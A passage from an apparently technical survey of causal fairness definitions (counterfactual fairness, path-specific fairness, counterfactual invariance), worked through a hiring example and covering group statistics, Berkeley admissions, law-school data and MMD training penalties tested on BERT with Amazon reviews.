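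To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the firm subtracts 2A from D and 3A from T and predicts U_D + U_T + S + 2.5. The constant 2.5 is the average of the subtracted 5A. Changing A no longer affects the prediction, but actual sales still include 5A, so the prediction is 2.5 too low on average for group 1 and 2.5 too high for group 0. The squared error is 2.5² + 1 = 7.25.

Under path-specific fairness, the firm can correct only T and predict D + U_T + S + 1.5. Kusner and colleagues note that a predictor can use a variable judged acceptable without removing A's contribution from it. The error is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, and changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 2, entirely through travel.

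The constant 1.5 gives everyone the average benefit of club ties. The firm could instead treat everyone as a member of group 0 and omit the constant, which is just as fair by this definition but raises the error to 5.5. Chiappa and Gillam faced a similar choice with their altered Berkeley data, where the bias affected both sexes. They averaged over the two sexes instead of using one as the baseline.

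Take an applicant from group 1 with U_D = 1, U_T = −1 and S = 1, so that D = 3 and T = 2:

| Predictor | Actual prediction | Prediction had A been 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6 | 1 |
| Counterfactually fair | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Only T corrected | 4.5 | 2.5 |

### When an accepted variable stands in for the attribute

The firm might reasonably fit an ordinary linear regression on D, U_T and S. None of these inputs carries A's influence through ties. But the fitted weight on D is 1.75, and the predictor becomes 1.75D + U_T + S + 0.75.

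The extra 0.75 arises because D helps predict A. The firm removed 3A from T, and people who offer more travel are more likely to belong to group 1, so the regression uses D to recover part of the 3A. The covariance of 3A and D is 1.5 and the variance of D is 2, so each extra day of travel adds 0.75 to the predicted value of 3A. The squared error falls from 3.25 to 2.125, but the gap between the groups grows from 2 to 3.5. The prediction for our applicant returns to 6, the same as with no constraint.

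The refitted predictor also overstates the effect of travel. Within either group, an extra day of travel adds 1 to sales, but the predictor adds 1.75 to its estimate. An applicant from group 0 who offers many days of travel therefore gets credit for club ties that they probably lack.

Path-specific fairness as usually defined does not rule this out, because the refitted prediction stays the same when A changes along the barred route only. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that earlier definitions require barred effects to be zero but do not specify how large accepted effects should be. They propose that an accepted effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome along the same path. In our example, A raises sales by 2 through travel. The predictor that gives D a weight of 1 passes this test, but the refitted one fails because A raises its prediction by 3.5 through travel.

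They tried the test on COMPAS, supposing that a court accepted differences due to age and sex but barred the direct and indirect effects of race. Race had a direct effect of 6 percentage points on the score and an indirect effect of 7.7 points, so the score failed on both. The accepted differences contributed 3.75 points to the gap in scores and 3.17 points to the gap in actual reoffending. These contributions were not significantly different, so the score passed on age and sex. If the court had also accepted the direct effect of race, the score would still have failed, because race had almost no direct effect on actual reoffending.

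The proposal seems a sensible addition, because a list of accepted variables doesn't limit how much a model can rely on them. But the proposal uses the real outcome as its standard. If customers bought more from travelling salespeople only when the salespeople belonged to group 1, a predictor that passed the test would preserve that preference.

### What the model receives as input

All the corrections so far need A as an input to turn D into U_D and T into U_T. Suppose the firm's lawyers forbid using A, so the model receives only D, T and S.

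A linear predictor that is invariant to A can then use D and T only in a combination where A cancels. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2 to D and 3 to T, so 3D − 2T changes by 6 − 6 = 0. The best such predictor is S + (3D − 2T)/13 + 2.5. Its error is about 9.17, compared with 9.25 for S alone, so adding the combination barely helps. The combination equals 3U_D − 2U_T, so the prediction rises with travel and falls with ties, although both increase sales. A cancels only because its effect on D and its effect on T are the same for every applicant.

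Nonlinear invariant predictors can do somewhat better. Adding 2 to D doesn't change its remainder after division by 2, so an invariant predictor can also use that remainder, much like the odd-or-even information in the example from Fawkes and Evans. If the noise is normally distributed, the best invariant predictor of any form has an error of about 8.6. With A as an input, the best one has an error of 7.25. Withholding the protected attribute therefore makes the fair predictor less accurate.

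The unaffected part of the input, X_Z^⊥, depends on which variables the model receives, because Veitch and colleagues define it relative to the model's own input. If the inputs are A, D, T and S, it consists of U_D, U_T and S. If A is left out, it contains S and certain combinations of D and T, although A affects both D and T.

Path-specific fairness is also harder to achieve without A. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that a linear predictor with no access to the attribute cannot in general cancel a barred influence without losing some accepted influence. Here the firm would have to drop T, which also discards the individual differences in U_T. The best linear predictor is then 1.75D + S + 0.75, with an error of 3.125, and D again acts as a proxy for A. Dropping T removes no accepted influence here, but it would if travel also helped people to build ties.

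### Neither definition contains the other

A predictor can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still break a path-specific rule that bars only some of the paths, because barring a set of paths limits only their combined effect. Path-specific fairness is therefore not simply a weaker version of counterfactual fairness, even though it bars fewer paths and Nilforoshan and colleagues describe it as a generalisation.

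The counterfactually fair predictor in our example does this. In terms of its inputs, it is D + T + S − 5A + 2.5. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2 through travel and 3 through ties, and subtracts 5 directly. The total effect is zero, but the effect along the barred routes is 3 − 5 = −2. Two applicants from different groups with the same D, U_T and S therefore get predictions that differ by 2. Someone who considers travel a legitimate reason for a difference could call this direct discrimination against group 1.

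A defender of counterfactual fairness would say that the same predictor uses U_D, U_T and S, none of which A affects, so there is no effect of A to cancel. This description follows Kusner and colleagues' suggestion to think of U as though someone had measured it from the beginning. The numbers are the same under either description. The disagreement is about whether two applicants are alike when they offer the same travel, or when they exceed their group's usual travel by the same amount. A linear predictor that satisfies both definitions has to ignore travel completely. The best such predictor is U_T + S + 2.5, with an error of 8.25.

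The definitions also differ on whether a predictor can use the part of the input tied to both Z and Y. An invariant predictor can't, even when that part is useful, but path-specific fairness allows it if the path Z → X → Y is considered acceptable.

The assumption that an association is purely spurious is meant to exclude such cases. Anthis and Veitch explain it as meaning that changing A does not affect Y, or the reverse. That is false in our example, where A adds 5 to sales. Yet the formal condition holds if A is one of the inputs. D and T can be computed from A, U_D, U_T and S, so the full input adds no information. If the inputs are only D, T and S, the condition correctly fails. Checking the causal graph for paths from A to Y is therefore safer than relying on the formula alone.

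### Choosing a narrower variable

Counterfactual invariance can be applied to any Z, so the firm could try to get the effect of path-specific fairness by choosing a narrower Z. For example, an employer worried about race could require the decision to be invariant to the name on an application. Race could then still influence the decision through the applicant's experience or qualifications. Kusner and colleagues describe randomising names in experiments as an intervention on one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

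In our example, the natural choice is Z = T. Ties affect none of the other inputs, so an invariant predictor leaves T out. This matches Kilbertus and colleagues' proof that leaving out a proxy is enough when no path leads from it to another feature. But the firm then loses U_T, and with it the information about which members of each group have unusually strong ties.

A worse problem is that invariance to T does not restrict the use of A, because A is a cause of T, not an effect. If A is available, the best predictor is D + 3A + S, with an error of 2. This predictor replaces each applicant's own ties with their group's average, so a member of group 1 with no ties still gets 3 points for them. The prediction rises by 5 when A changes, the same amount as with no constraint. If the firm withholds A, the best linear predictor is 1.75D + S + 0.75, in which D partly acts as a proxy for A.

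A narrower Z therefore gives the same result as path-specific fairness only when every barred route passes through Z, Z contains no individual information worth keeping, and the predictor cannot bring the barred influence back through the attribute itself. A name on a job application may come close to meeting these conditions, since it reveals little about a person's ability. But the employer would still have to keep race out of the inputs and check whether accepted variables had become substitutes for it.

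### Group statistics for each predictor

Each predictor is a multiple of A plus independent noise, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly when the total effect of A is zero. Only the two counterfactually fair predictors meet this condition, and the one that corrects only T does not.

Equalized odds compares people who make the same sales. Sales are 5A plus four noise terms of equal variance, assumed here to be normally distributed, and the counterfactually fair predictor U_D + U_T + S + 2.5 contains three of the four. If two people from different groups have the same sales, the noise terms of the person in group 1 add up to 5 less. On average, three quarters of that difference comes from the terms in the predictor, so the prediction for the person in group 1 is 3.75 lower on average.

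The firm could add 3.75A to satisfy equalized odds. The resulting predictor, D + T + S − 1.25A + 0.625, has an error of only 1.39, but A adds 1.75 through routes that the firm wanted to block. The predictor 1.75D + S + 0.75 also comes very close to equalized odds, although it was not designed to, and it uses travel as a proxy for group membership.

The table lists the predictors from most to least accurate. The middle columns show how much the prediction changes when A goes from 0 to 1. The total is also the average gap in predictions between the groups. "Gap at equal sales" is the average prediction for group 1 minus that for group 0, among people with the same Y.

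| How the firm obtains it | Predictor | Change through D | Change through other routes | Total change | Gap at equal sales | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | D + T + S | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Equalized odds | D + T + S − 1.25A + 0.625 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Invariance to T, with A as an input | D + 3A + S | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| T corrected, weights refitted | 1.75D + U_T + S + 0.75 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −1.19 | 2.125 |
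| T left out, without A as an input | 1.75D + S + 0.75 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 3.125 |
| T corrected, original weights | D + U_T + S + 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.75 | 3.25 |
| Counterfactual fairness, with A as an input | U_D + U_T + S + 2.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3.75 | 7.25 |
| Counterfactual fairness, linear, without A | S + (3D − 2T)/13 + 2.5 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0 | −1.35 | 9.17 |

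## Do equal group statistics show that a predictor is counterfactually fair?

In the hiring example, a predictor satisfied demographic parity exactly when it was counterfactually fair. Such an equivalence is useful because anyone with the data can compare groups, while nobody can observe the prediction a person would have received in another group. In many causal graphs, a counterfactually fair predictor must equalize a particular statistic across groups, and the graph determines which one. But inferring counterfactual fairness from equal statistics requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

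### What counterfactual fairness implies about groups

An invariant prediction depends only on X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect. If X_Z^⊥ is independent of Z, the prediction is too. Veitch and colleagues used this to prove their Theorem 3.2 by tracing the paths between X_Z^⊥ and Z. Here U is a hidden common cause and S is selection into the dataset.

| Causal structure | Main path between X_Z^⊥ and Z | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
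|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input (anti-causal) | X_Z^⊥ ← Y, then confounding or selection | Equalized odds |
| The input affects the label, with confounding | X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z | Demographic parity |
| The input affects the label, with selection | X_Z^⊥ → Y → S ← Z | Equalized odds, if the association is purely spurious |

In the anti-causal structure, every path from X_Z^⊥ to Z begins with an arrow from Y into X_Z^⊥. Y therefore cannot be a collider on any of these paths, so conditioning on Y blocks them all.

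With confounding in the causal direction, Y is a collider, so it blocks the path. It also blocks the other path, X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_{Y∧Z} ← Z, which runs through the part of the input tied to both Y and Z. The prediction is therefore independent of Z as long as we don't condition on Y.

Selection reverses this because the dataset contains only selected cases, which opens the path through S, and conditioning on Y blocks that path. But conditioning on Y also opens the path through X_{Y∧Z}, so the theorem requires the association to be purely spurious, which removes the path through X_{Y∧Z}. If confounding and selection both occur in the causal direction, neither statistic has to be equal across groups, because conditioning on Y closes one path and opens the other.

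A film-review classifier shows why the choice of statistic matters. Suppose that 80 percent of favourable reviews and 10 percent of unfavourable ones contain the word "superb", whatever the genre. The dataset includes most comedies but only the better horror films, so half of the comedy reviews and 90 percent of the horror reviews are favourable. A classifier that labels a review favourable whenever it contains "superb" is invariant to genre. It labels 45 percent of the comedy reviews and 73 percent of the horror reviews favourable, which violates demographic parity, but it correctly labels 80 percent of the favourable reviews in both genres. A developer who required demographic parity would therefore reject this classifier even though it is invariant to genre, and a training penalty based on the wrong statistic would also count against it.

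When Z is a protected attribute, the theorem bears on the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, which usually cannot both hold. Veitch and colleagues point out in their Remark 3.3 that each follows from counterfactual fairness under a different causal structure. One could then treat counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement, and use demographic parity when the causal structure has confounding and equalized odds otherwise. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound. It would at least give a reason for choosing one criterion over the other, though the choice would depend on having the right causal graph.

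The theorem also assumes that Z and the unaffected part have no common cause. This assumption fails for the age-only predictor in the COMPAS model, which is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity if one group is younger. Silva makes the same point about any feature that is associated with the protected attribute but not affected by it.

Fawkes and Evans cover such cases with a more general rule. A set of variables W is a valid adjustment set if comparing cases with the same W leaves only the causal effect of Z on the prediction. In symbols,

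P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_w P(f(X) = y | W = w, Z = z) × P(W = w).

They prove that an invariant prediction is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set. The argument compares cases that have the same W but different values of Z, say 0 and 1:

1. Since W is a valid adjustment set, the predictions that the Z = 0 cases would receive with Z = 1 have the same distribution as the predictions that the Z = 1 cases actually receive.
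2. Since the predictor is invariant, changing Z to 1 would not change the predictions of the Z = 0 cases.
3. The actual predictions therefore have the same distribution in both sets of cases.

In the COMPAS model, age and gender form a valid adjustment set, so a counterfactually fair score must have the same distribution for white and non-white defendants of the same age and gender, though the overall distributions may differ. In general, the score must have the same distribution across groups conditional on the adjustment set W. This condition is demographic parity when W is empty and equalized odds when W is the label. The proof does not use X_Z^⊥, so the gap in Veitch and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 does not affect it.

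### Three cases where the implication may run both ways

Anthis and Veitch argue that in some settings a group statistic is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They assume that nothing in the model affects A and that the association between A and Y is purely spurious. They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, and never because effects happen to cancel exactly. Under their Theorem 2, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to:

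- demographic parity if and only if no open path joins X_A^⊥ and A
- equalized odds if and only if every path between X_A^⊥ and A is either blocked by a variable other than Y, or open and passes through Y
- calibration if and only if every path between Y and A is either blocked by a variable other than X_A^⊥, or open and passes through X_A^⊥

Counterfactual fairness implies equal group statistics for the same reason as before. The converse follows from faithfulness. If a prediction used something that A affects, there would be an open path from A to the prediction, and under faithfulness the predictions would then differ between groups. So if the predictions do not differ, they use nothing that A affects.

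Anthis and Veitch apply the theorem to three common sources of bias:

| Source of bias | Example | Path between X_A^⊥ and A | Equivalent statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police are likelier to record crimes by one group | X_A^⊥ → true label → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Only people who had a lab test are in the data, and both disease and social status make a test likelier | X_A^⊥ → Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
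| Selection on predictors | Only a bank's customers are in the data, and both finances and group membership affect who becomes one | X_A^⊥ → S ← A | Calibration |

They tried this on the Adult income data with a simulated attribute, which they assigned to half of the people. To make the attribute affect an input, they changed the recorded race of people who had it to "Other" with probability 0.8. They then introduced each bias in turn. Their fair predictor averages what an ordinary model would predict for a person with and without the attribute, weighted by the size of each group. It produced these differences between the groups:

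| Statistic | With measurement error | With selection on the label | With selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, the difference that should be zero is at most 0.004 in size, and the other two are at least 0.078. This is good evidence that a counterfactually fair predictor has the expected equal statistic. The experiment did not test whether a predictor with equal statistics is fair, because it started with a fair predictor and then measured its statistics.

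The proof for calibration also has a problem, because it conditions on the whole unaffected part of the input, whereas calibration conditions only on the prediction, which may contain less information. Suppose that A does not affect income, and that a bank approves everyone with a middle or high income. Among approved customers, 60 percent of middle earners and 90 percent of high earners repay. Because of who chooses this bank, middle earners make up 80 percent of approved customers in one group and 20 percent in the other. The decision depends only on income, so it is counterfactually fair, but 66 percent of approved customers repay in the first group and 84 percent in the second. A counterfactually fair predictor therefore need not be calibrated, although calibration would hold here if the bank reported a separate repayment probability for each income level.

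### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) made a much stronger claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They require a person's latent variables to be independent of the protected attribute A. A counterfactually fair predictor then satisfies demographic parity, because averaging over everyone's latent variables gives the same result in each group. Silva accepts this for the simplest causal graph, where the only inputs are A, features that A affects and independent noise.

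The dispute is about their Theorem 4, under which any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can become counterfactually fair through a trivial modification:

1. Take a predictor that satisfies demographic parity.
2. Declare its output to be an estimate of the person's latent variable, u.
3. Define a new predictor that simply returns u.

The variable u is independent of A by assumption, as a latent variable should be. Changing A while holding u fixed does not change the new prediction, so the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair, even though it makes the same prediction for each person as the old one.

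This works because the modeller chooses the causal model after seeing the predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their setting lets them build a model of their choice. They note that Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given.

That freedom defeats most of the definition's purpose. A university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting 30 percent of women by test score and 30 percent of men by lottery. Under the construction, "gets admitted" would become a personal trait that sex does not affect, so the policy would count as counterfactually fair. But a woman with an excellent score would have faced a lottery had she been a man. Silva calls this error reification, which here means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

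Rosenblatt and Witter also used the law-school data to compare Kusner and colleagues' methods with two simple corrections that move each student's score from its position within the student's group to the same position in the whole population. The Level 2 method, based on latent knowledge, and both corrections produced predictions with no detectable difference between the four combinations of race and sex. The corrections were slightly more accurate, with errors of 0.919 and 0.921 compared with 0.936. But the corrections ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the Level 2 method. This surprised Rosenblatt and Witter because, by their theorem, all three methods met both definitions.

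We should expect some of this instability because, as Silva points out, law-school grades are hard to predict. The disagreement is also less surprising if the definitions differ. The corrections are guaranteed to be counterfactually fair only under the trivial model, in which their own output is the latent variable, whereas the Level 2 predictions are fair under a model in which knowledge affects exam scores and grades.

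Group statistics can still help test a causal model. The model behind the Level 3 method requires its residuals, the parts of exam scores and grades that race and sex do not predict, to be independent of race and sex. In the data, the distributions of the residuals differed between the groups, and so did those of the predictions (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). This is strong evidence that the causal model was wrong, although equal distributions would not have proved it right.

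### Equal distributions, different people

Silva gives a counterexample to the claim with only one feature, X. The potential outcomes X(0) and X(1) are normally distributed, and A is independent of both, as it would be in a randomised experiment. The predictor is the number of standard deviations X lies above or below the average of the person's group. To keep the numbers simple, suppose both potential outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The prediction is then just X.

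The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. A person in group 0 with a prediction of 2 has X(0) = 2, so their X(1) is normally distributed with mean 0.5 × 2 = 1 and variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. In the other group, this person would probably have received a lower prediction, with only about a 12 percent chance of 2 or more. Someone with a prediction of −2 would have gained 1 on average. These gains and losses balance across the population, so comparing the groups does not reveal them.

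If the correlation were 1, changing A would not change anyone's prediction, and the predictor would be counterfactually fair. If it were −1, changing A would turn a prediction of 2 into −2. Nobody appears in the data under both values of A, so we could not distinguish these cases even with a perfect experiment.

A causal model can fill the gap by assumption. If X = A + ε, and a person's noise term ε would be the same in either group, the potential outcomes of X have a correlation of 1. A linear predictor aA + bX then equals (a + b)A + bε. Demographic parity requires a + b = 0, so the predictor reduces to bε, which is counterfactually fair. In Silva's summary, demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, which is a far less interesting result than an equivalence.

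Even when X = A + ε, equal group statistics don't guarantee counterfactual fairness unless the predictor is linear. Suppose ε is distributed symmetrically around zero, and a predictor returns ε for people in group 0 and −ε for people in group 1. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but changing a person's group would reverse the sign of their prediction.

### How many predictions could change?

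Fawkes and Evans show how little the data may reveal, with an example that has only two yes-or-no variables. Suppose half of each group receives a positive prediction. Each person belongs to one of four types, according to what they would receive in each group. All three populations below fit the data:

| Always positive | Always negative | Positive only in group 1 | Positive only in group 0 | Predictions unaffected by group |
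|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In general, if a share λ of people always get a positive prediction and the same share always get a negative one, each of the other two types has a share of ½ − λ. The probability that a person's prediction would stay the same is then 2λ. Since λ can be anything from 0 to ½, the same data fit any probability from 0 to 1. The predictor is invariant only if λ = ½.

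Equal positive rates are least informative when the rate is one half. If only 10 percent of each group received positive predictions, then by Fawkes and Evans's formula at least 80 percent of predictions would stay the same if people's group changed. At most 20 percent could change, with 10 percent of people positive only in group 0 and a different 10 percent positive only in group 1. In that case, everyone who received a positive prediction would have received a negative one in the other group.

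Equal statistics do establish a weaker property, distributional invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that if W is a valid adjustment set, independence given W is equivalent to distributional invariance given W. In all three populations above, half of the people would receive positive predictions if everyone were placed in group 1. We can therefore learn from group statistics whether membership of a group lowers people's chances on average, provided we adjust for the right variables.

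### What faithfulness and the causal model contribute

Anthis and Veitch infer counterfactual fairness from equal group statistics, while Fawkes and Evans deny that this is possible. Their results are compatible because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which excludes the first two populations in the table. In those populations, group membership changes many people's predictions, but the changes cancel exactly.

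The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If someone drew the shares of the four types at random, the shares of "positive only in group 1" and "positive only in group 0" would almost never be exactly equal. Fawkes and Evans use similar mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion, because they consider only models that already satisfy the independence. In these models, the two shares are equal but almost never zero.

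Both statements are correct, so the choice between them depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who thinks an attribute often has no effect at all can reasonably take equal rates as a sign of no effect, but someone who thinks race or sex influences nearly everything a little has no reason to.

The argument from coincidence also fails if a developer has trained or adjusted the predictor to equalise the groups, because the equality is then deliberate. Silva points out that building a predictor to satisfy demographic parity is like creating an unfaithful distribution, in which the influence of A through X cancels its direct influence. Yet Anthis and Veitch propose achieving counterfactual fairness with tools that equalise group statistics as one of the main uses of their theorem. Faithfulness seems hardest to defend in this use, and is more plausible for a predictor that nobody has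 adjusted.

Causal knowledge can sometimes replace the faithfulness assumption. Suppose we know that belonging to group 1 never turns a negative prediction into a positive one. Then nobody is "positive only in group 1". Equal rates require that type to be as common as "positive only in group 0", so nobody is of the second type either, and demographic parity would imply counterfactual fairness. The assumption might be reasonable for a predictor whose only flaw is prejudice against group 1, but not if someone has corrected the predictor by raising some of that group's scores.

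### Testing the admissions decisions at Berkeley

The same gap between data and fairness appears in statistical tests. Bhadane and colleagues compared several ways of saying that sex had no direct effect on admission at Berkeley. If department choice and admission have no hidden common cause, these run from weak to strict:

- **Observational:** within each department, admission is independent of sex.
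- **Interventional:** if someone could set both sex and department, the admission rate in each department would not depend on sex.
- **Counterfactual:** no applicant's result in any department would change with their sex.

The counterfactual condition holds exactly when the graph has no arrow from sex to admission. The fairness conditions differ, but Bhadane and colleagues prove that they allow exactly the same distributions of data, so any dataset that satisfies the observational condition could have come from a model that satisfies the strictest one. The test for every condition is therefore whether men and women have the same admission rate within each department. Unequal rates are evidence against every version of fairness, but the test cannot establish that a predictor is counterfactually fair.

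One of their examples amounts to a department that tosses a fair coin for each applicant. On heads it admits a man or rejects a woman, and on tails it does the reverse. The department admits half of each sex, so it satisfies both the observational and the interventional conditions, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. A simpler problem is that the observational condition holds automatically if only men apply, because there are no women to compare them with.

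If department and admission may have a hidden common cause, the test changes, but the interventional, counterfactual and graphical conditions still share a single one. It is the inequality described earlier, which the Berkeley data passed with almost no chance of failing. The causal assumptions therefore affect what a researcher can test more than the choice among these definitions does.

Tests can be more decisive when the definition of fairness covers all influence of sex on the decision. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in their models Kusner and colleagues' definition implies demographic parity, even with the hidden common cause. The gap of about 10 percentage points between male and female admission rates is therefore strong evidence that the decisions were not counterfactually fair by that definition, whatever the reason for women's choice of department.

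### Parity among people of equal ability

The optimal-transport method of Generali Lince and colleagues relies on the result that, when noise is redrawn, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same ability, V. This requires a way to recover V exactly, and V must be independent of the protected attribute.

The equivalence follows from the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Abduction recovers only the person's V. Action changes their group. Prediction then draws new features at random from those of people in the other group with the same V. The counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as the actual predictions for those people, which we can estimate from ordinary data if V is known. Redrawing the noise removes the unknown correlation that Silva's counterexample depends on.

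How strict this condition is depends on what V includes. If V contained no information, the condition would be ordinary demographic parity, and Rosenblatt and Witter's equivalence would hold. If V included everything about a person except their group and its effects, each person would have only one possible prediction in each group, and the condition would require those two predictions to be equal. Much of the dispute can be seen as a disagreement about how much of a person stays the same when their group changes.

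Generali Lince and colleagues built a dataset that makes the difference easy to see. Ability ranges from 0 to 1. The feature X is ability plus noise in one group and minus ability plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to X. The most able people therefore tend to have the highest values of X in one group and the lowest in the other. A method that enforces overall demographic parity matches high values in one group with high values in the other, so it treats the most able people in one group like the least able in the other. It removed the overall gap but left 25 percent of the original unfairness among people of equal ability, while the new method removed both.

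On the law-school data, with ability estimated by Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, the overall-parity method reduced unfairness between Black and white students of equal ability to 8.8 percent of its original level, and the new method reduced it to 0.9 percent. When the researchers instead estimated ability with a neural network, the overall-parity method removed more than 99 percent of the overall gap but made unfairness among students of equal ability 16.6 times as large as in the original model. The new method reduced that unfairness to 20 percent of its original level.

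These figures are reliable only if the estimates of ability are, and an ordinary group comparison casts doubt on the neural network's estimate. A predictor that used only this estimate still had 69 percent of the original model's overall gap between Black and white students. If the estimated ability had been independent of race, as the theory requires, that gap would have been close to zero.

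## Can invariance be trained and tested when the counterfactual input is never observed?

Nobody can observe how a review would have read if its author had been disappointed instead of pleased, so training an invariant model requires a substitute for the missing input. Developers can train on ordinary data with a penalty for violating a statistical condition across groups that every invariant model satisfies, or they can create the missing inputs by editing real ones. Both methods can make a model much less sensitive to a chosen variable, but a penalty cannot guarantee invariance, and an edited input tests only the model's response to what the edit changes.

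### Penalties based on group statistics

Veitch and colleagues turned the group statistics in their Theorem 3.2 into two training penalties, which they wrote for a yes-or-no label Y and a yes-or-no Z. Both use the MMD:

- The marginal penalty is the MMD between the model's predictions for cases with Z = 0 and its predictions for cases with Z = 1.
- The conditional penalty computes the same distance separately for cases with Y = 0 and cases with Y = 1, then adds the two.

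The squared MMD is the average similarity of two predictions from the first group, plus the same average for the second group, minus twice the average similarity of two predictions from different groups. Similarity is 1 for two equal predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both groups have the same distribution of predictions, all three averages are equal and the squared MMD is zero. Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

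The causal structure determines which penalty to use. The marginal penalty applies when the input affects the label and the association between Y and Z comes from confounding. The conditional penalty applies when the label affects the input, or when the association comes from selection. A penalty of zero does not prove invariance, since Fawkes and Evans showed that little can be inferred from group statistics alone about how many individual predictions would change.

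### Stress tests on Amazon reviews

In 2021 Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties on BERT, an early language model, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. Their first experiment used an artificial Z. They simulated a coin toss for each review, and the result determined whether they added the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to common words such as "the". They could then produce an exact counterfactual, the text that the other result would have given, by swapping the suffixes. The model had to predict whether each review came with a high rating. They sampled the reviews so that the rating matched the coin toss only 30 percent of the time, which made the suffix a useful but spurious clue.

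This problem is anti-causal, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty matches it. That penalty reduced the share of predicted labels that changed with the suffix to 1.4 percent, with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8 percent, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. We should expect this loss of accuracy, because 70 percent of the reviews with one suffix had high ratings, compared with 30 percent of those with the other, so even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity.

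In the second experiment, Z was the sentiment of the review, with the star rating as a stand-in. In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review had received many "helpful" votes. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". For the stress test, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty, probably because 70 percent of the negative reviews but only 30 percent of the positive ones had the clothing tag. A model can satisfy demographic parity on such data by using sentiment to offset the difference rather than ignoring it.

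The suffix swap is a full counterfactual because the researchers invented the mechanism, whereas the adjective swap changes only a surface cue. If a delighted customer wrote a long and detailed review, it stays long and detailed after the adjectives are swapped.

### A condition strong enough to guarantee invariance

Veitch and colleagues penalise violations of a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Quinzan and colleagues looked for a sufficient condition for distributional invariance, which means that changing A does not change the distribution of predictions among cases that share the observed facts W.

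Their theorem needs a known causal graph and a set of variables S that adjusts for confounding. It also assumes that only A, other features in W, and noise terms can directly cause the features in W, and that different noise values always produce different feature values, so one can recover the noise exactly from the data. Under these assumptions, a predictor is invariant if its predictions are independent of A and W together, given S.

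This condition is very demanding. Suppose a model's inputs are A, a feature L that A affects, and a confounder S. Among cases with the same S, the prediction is a function of A and L, so it can be independent of them only if it is constant. The model can therefore use S alone. In the red-car example, the condition would rule out the counterfactually fair predictor X − A. Fully meeting the condition brings the method close to Kusner and colleagues' Level 1, which uses only variables that A does not affect.

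Quinzan and colleagues use the condition as a penalty whose strength, γ, the developer can adjust. For each value of S, the penalty measures how far the joint distribution of the predictions with A and W is from what it would be if the predictions were independent of A and W. It can handle continuous attributes such as age, and several attributes at once. To choose γ, they suggest setting a limit on lost accuracy, for example 5 percent, and finding the largest γ that stays within it. The remaining unfairness therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up.

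Quinzan and colleagues say that invariance is generally untestable from ordinary data, so they ran simulations in which they knew every equation. They computed each case's predictions under many values of A, took the variance, and averaged it over all cases. The result, which they call the variance of counterfactuals (VCF), is zero only if the predictor is invariant. In the table, all figures are multiplied by 1,000:

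| Method | Squared error, scenario 1 | VCF, scenario 1 | Squared error, scenario 2 | VCF, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalty (γ = 0.001) | 0.01 | 54.9 | 0.0006 | 56.0 |
| Stronger penalty (γ = 1) | 3.5 | 48.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Only variables that A does not affect | 10.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Those variables plus residuals | 2.7 | 59.5 | 4.0 | 26.2 |

In scenario 2, the stronger penalty removed almost all of A's influence and still gave more accurate predictions than either method based on Kusner and colleagues' work. In scenario 1, the same γ removed only about a tenth of the influence. A developer without the true equations could not calculate these VCF figures and would have to rely on the penalty as a guide. The residual method did badly in both scenarios because it assumes additive noise, which neither scenario has.

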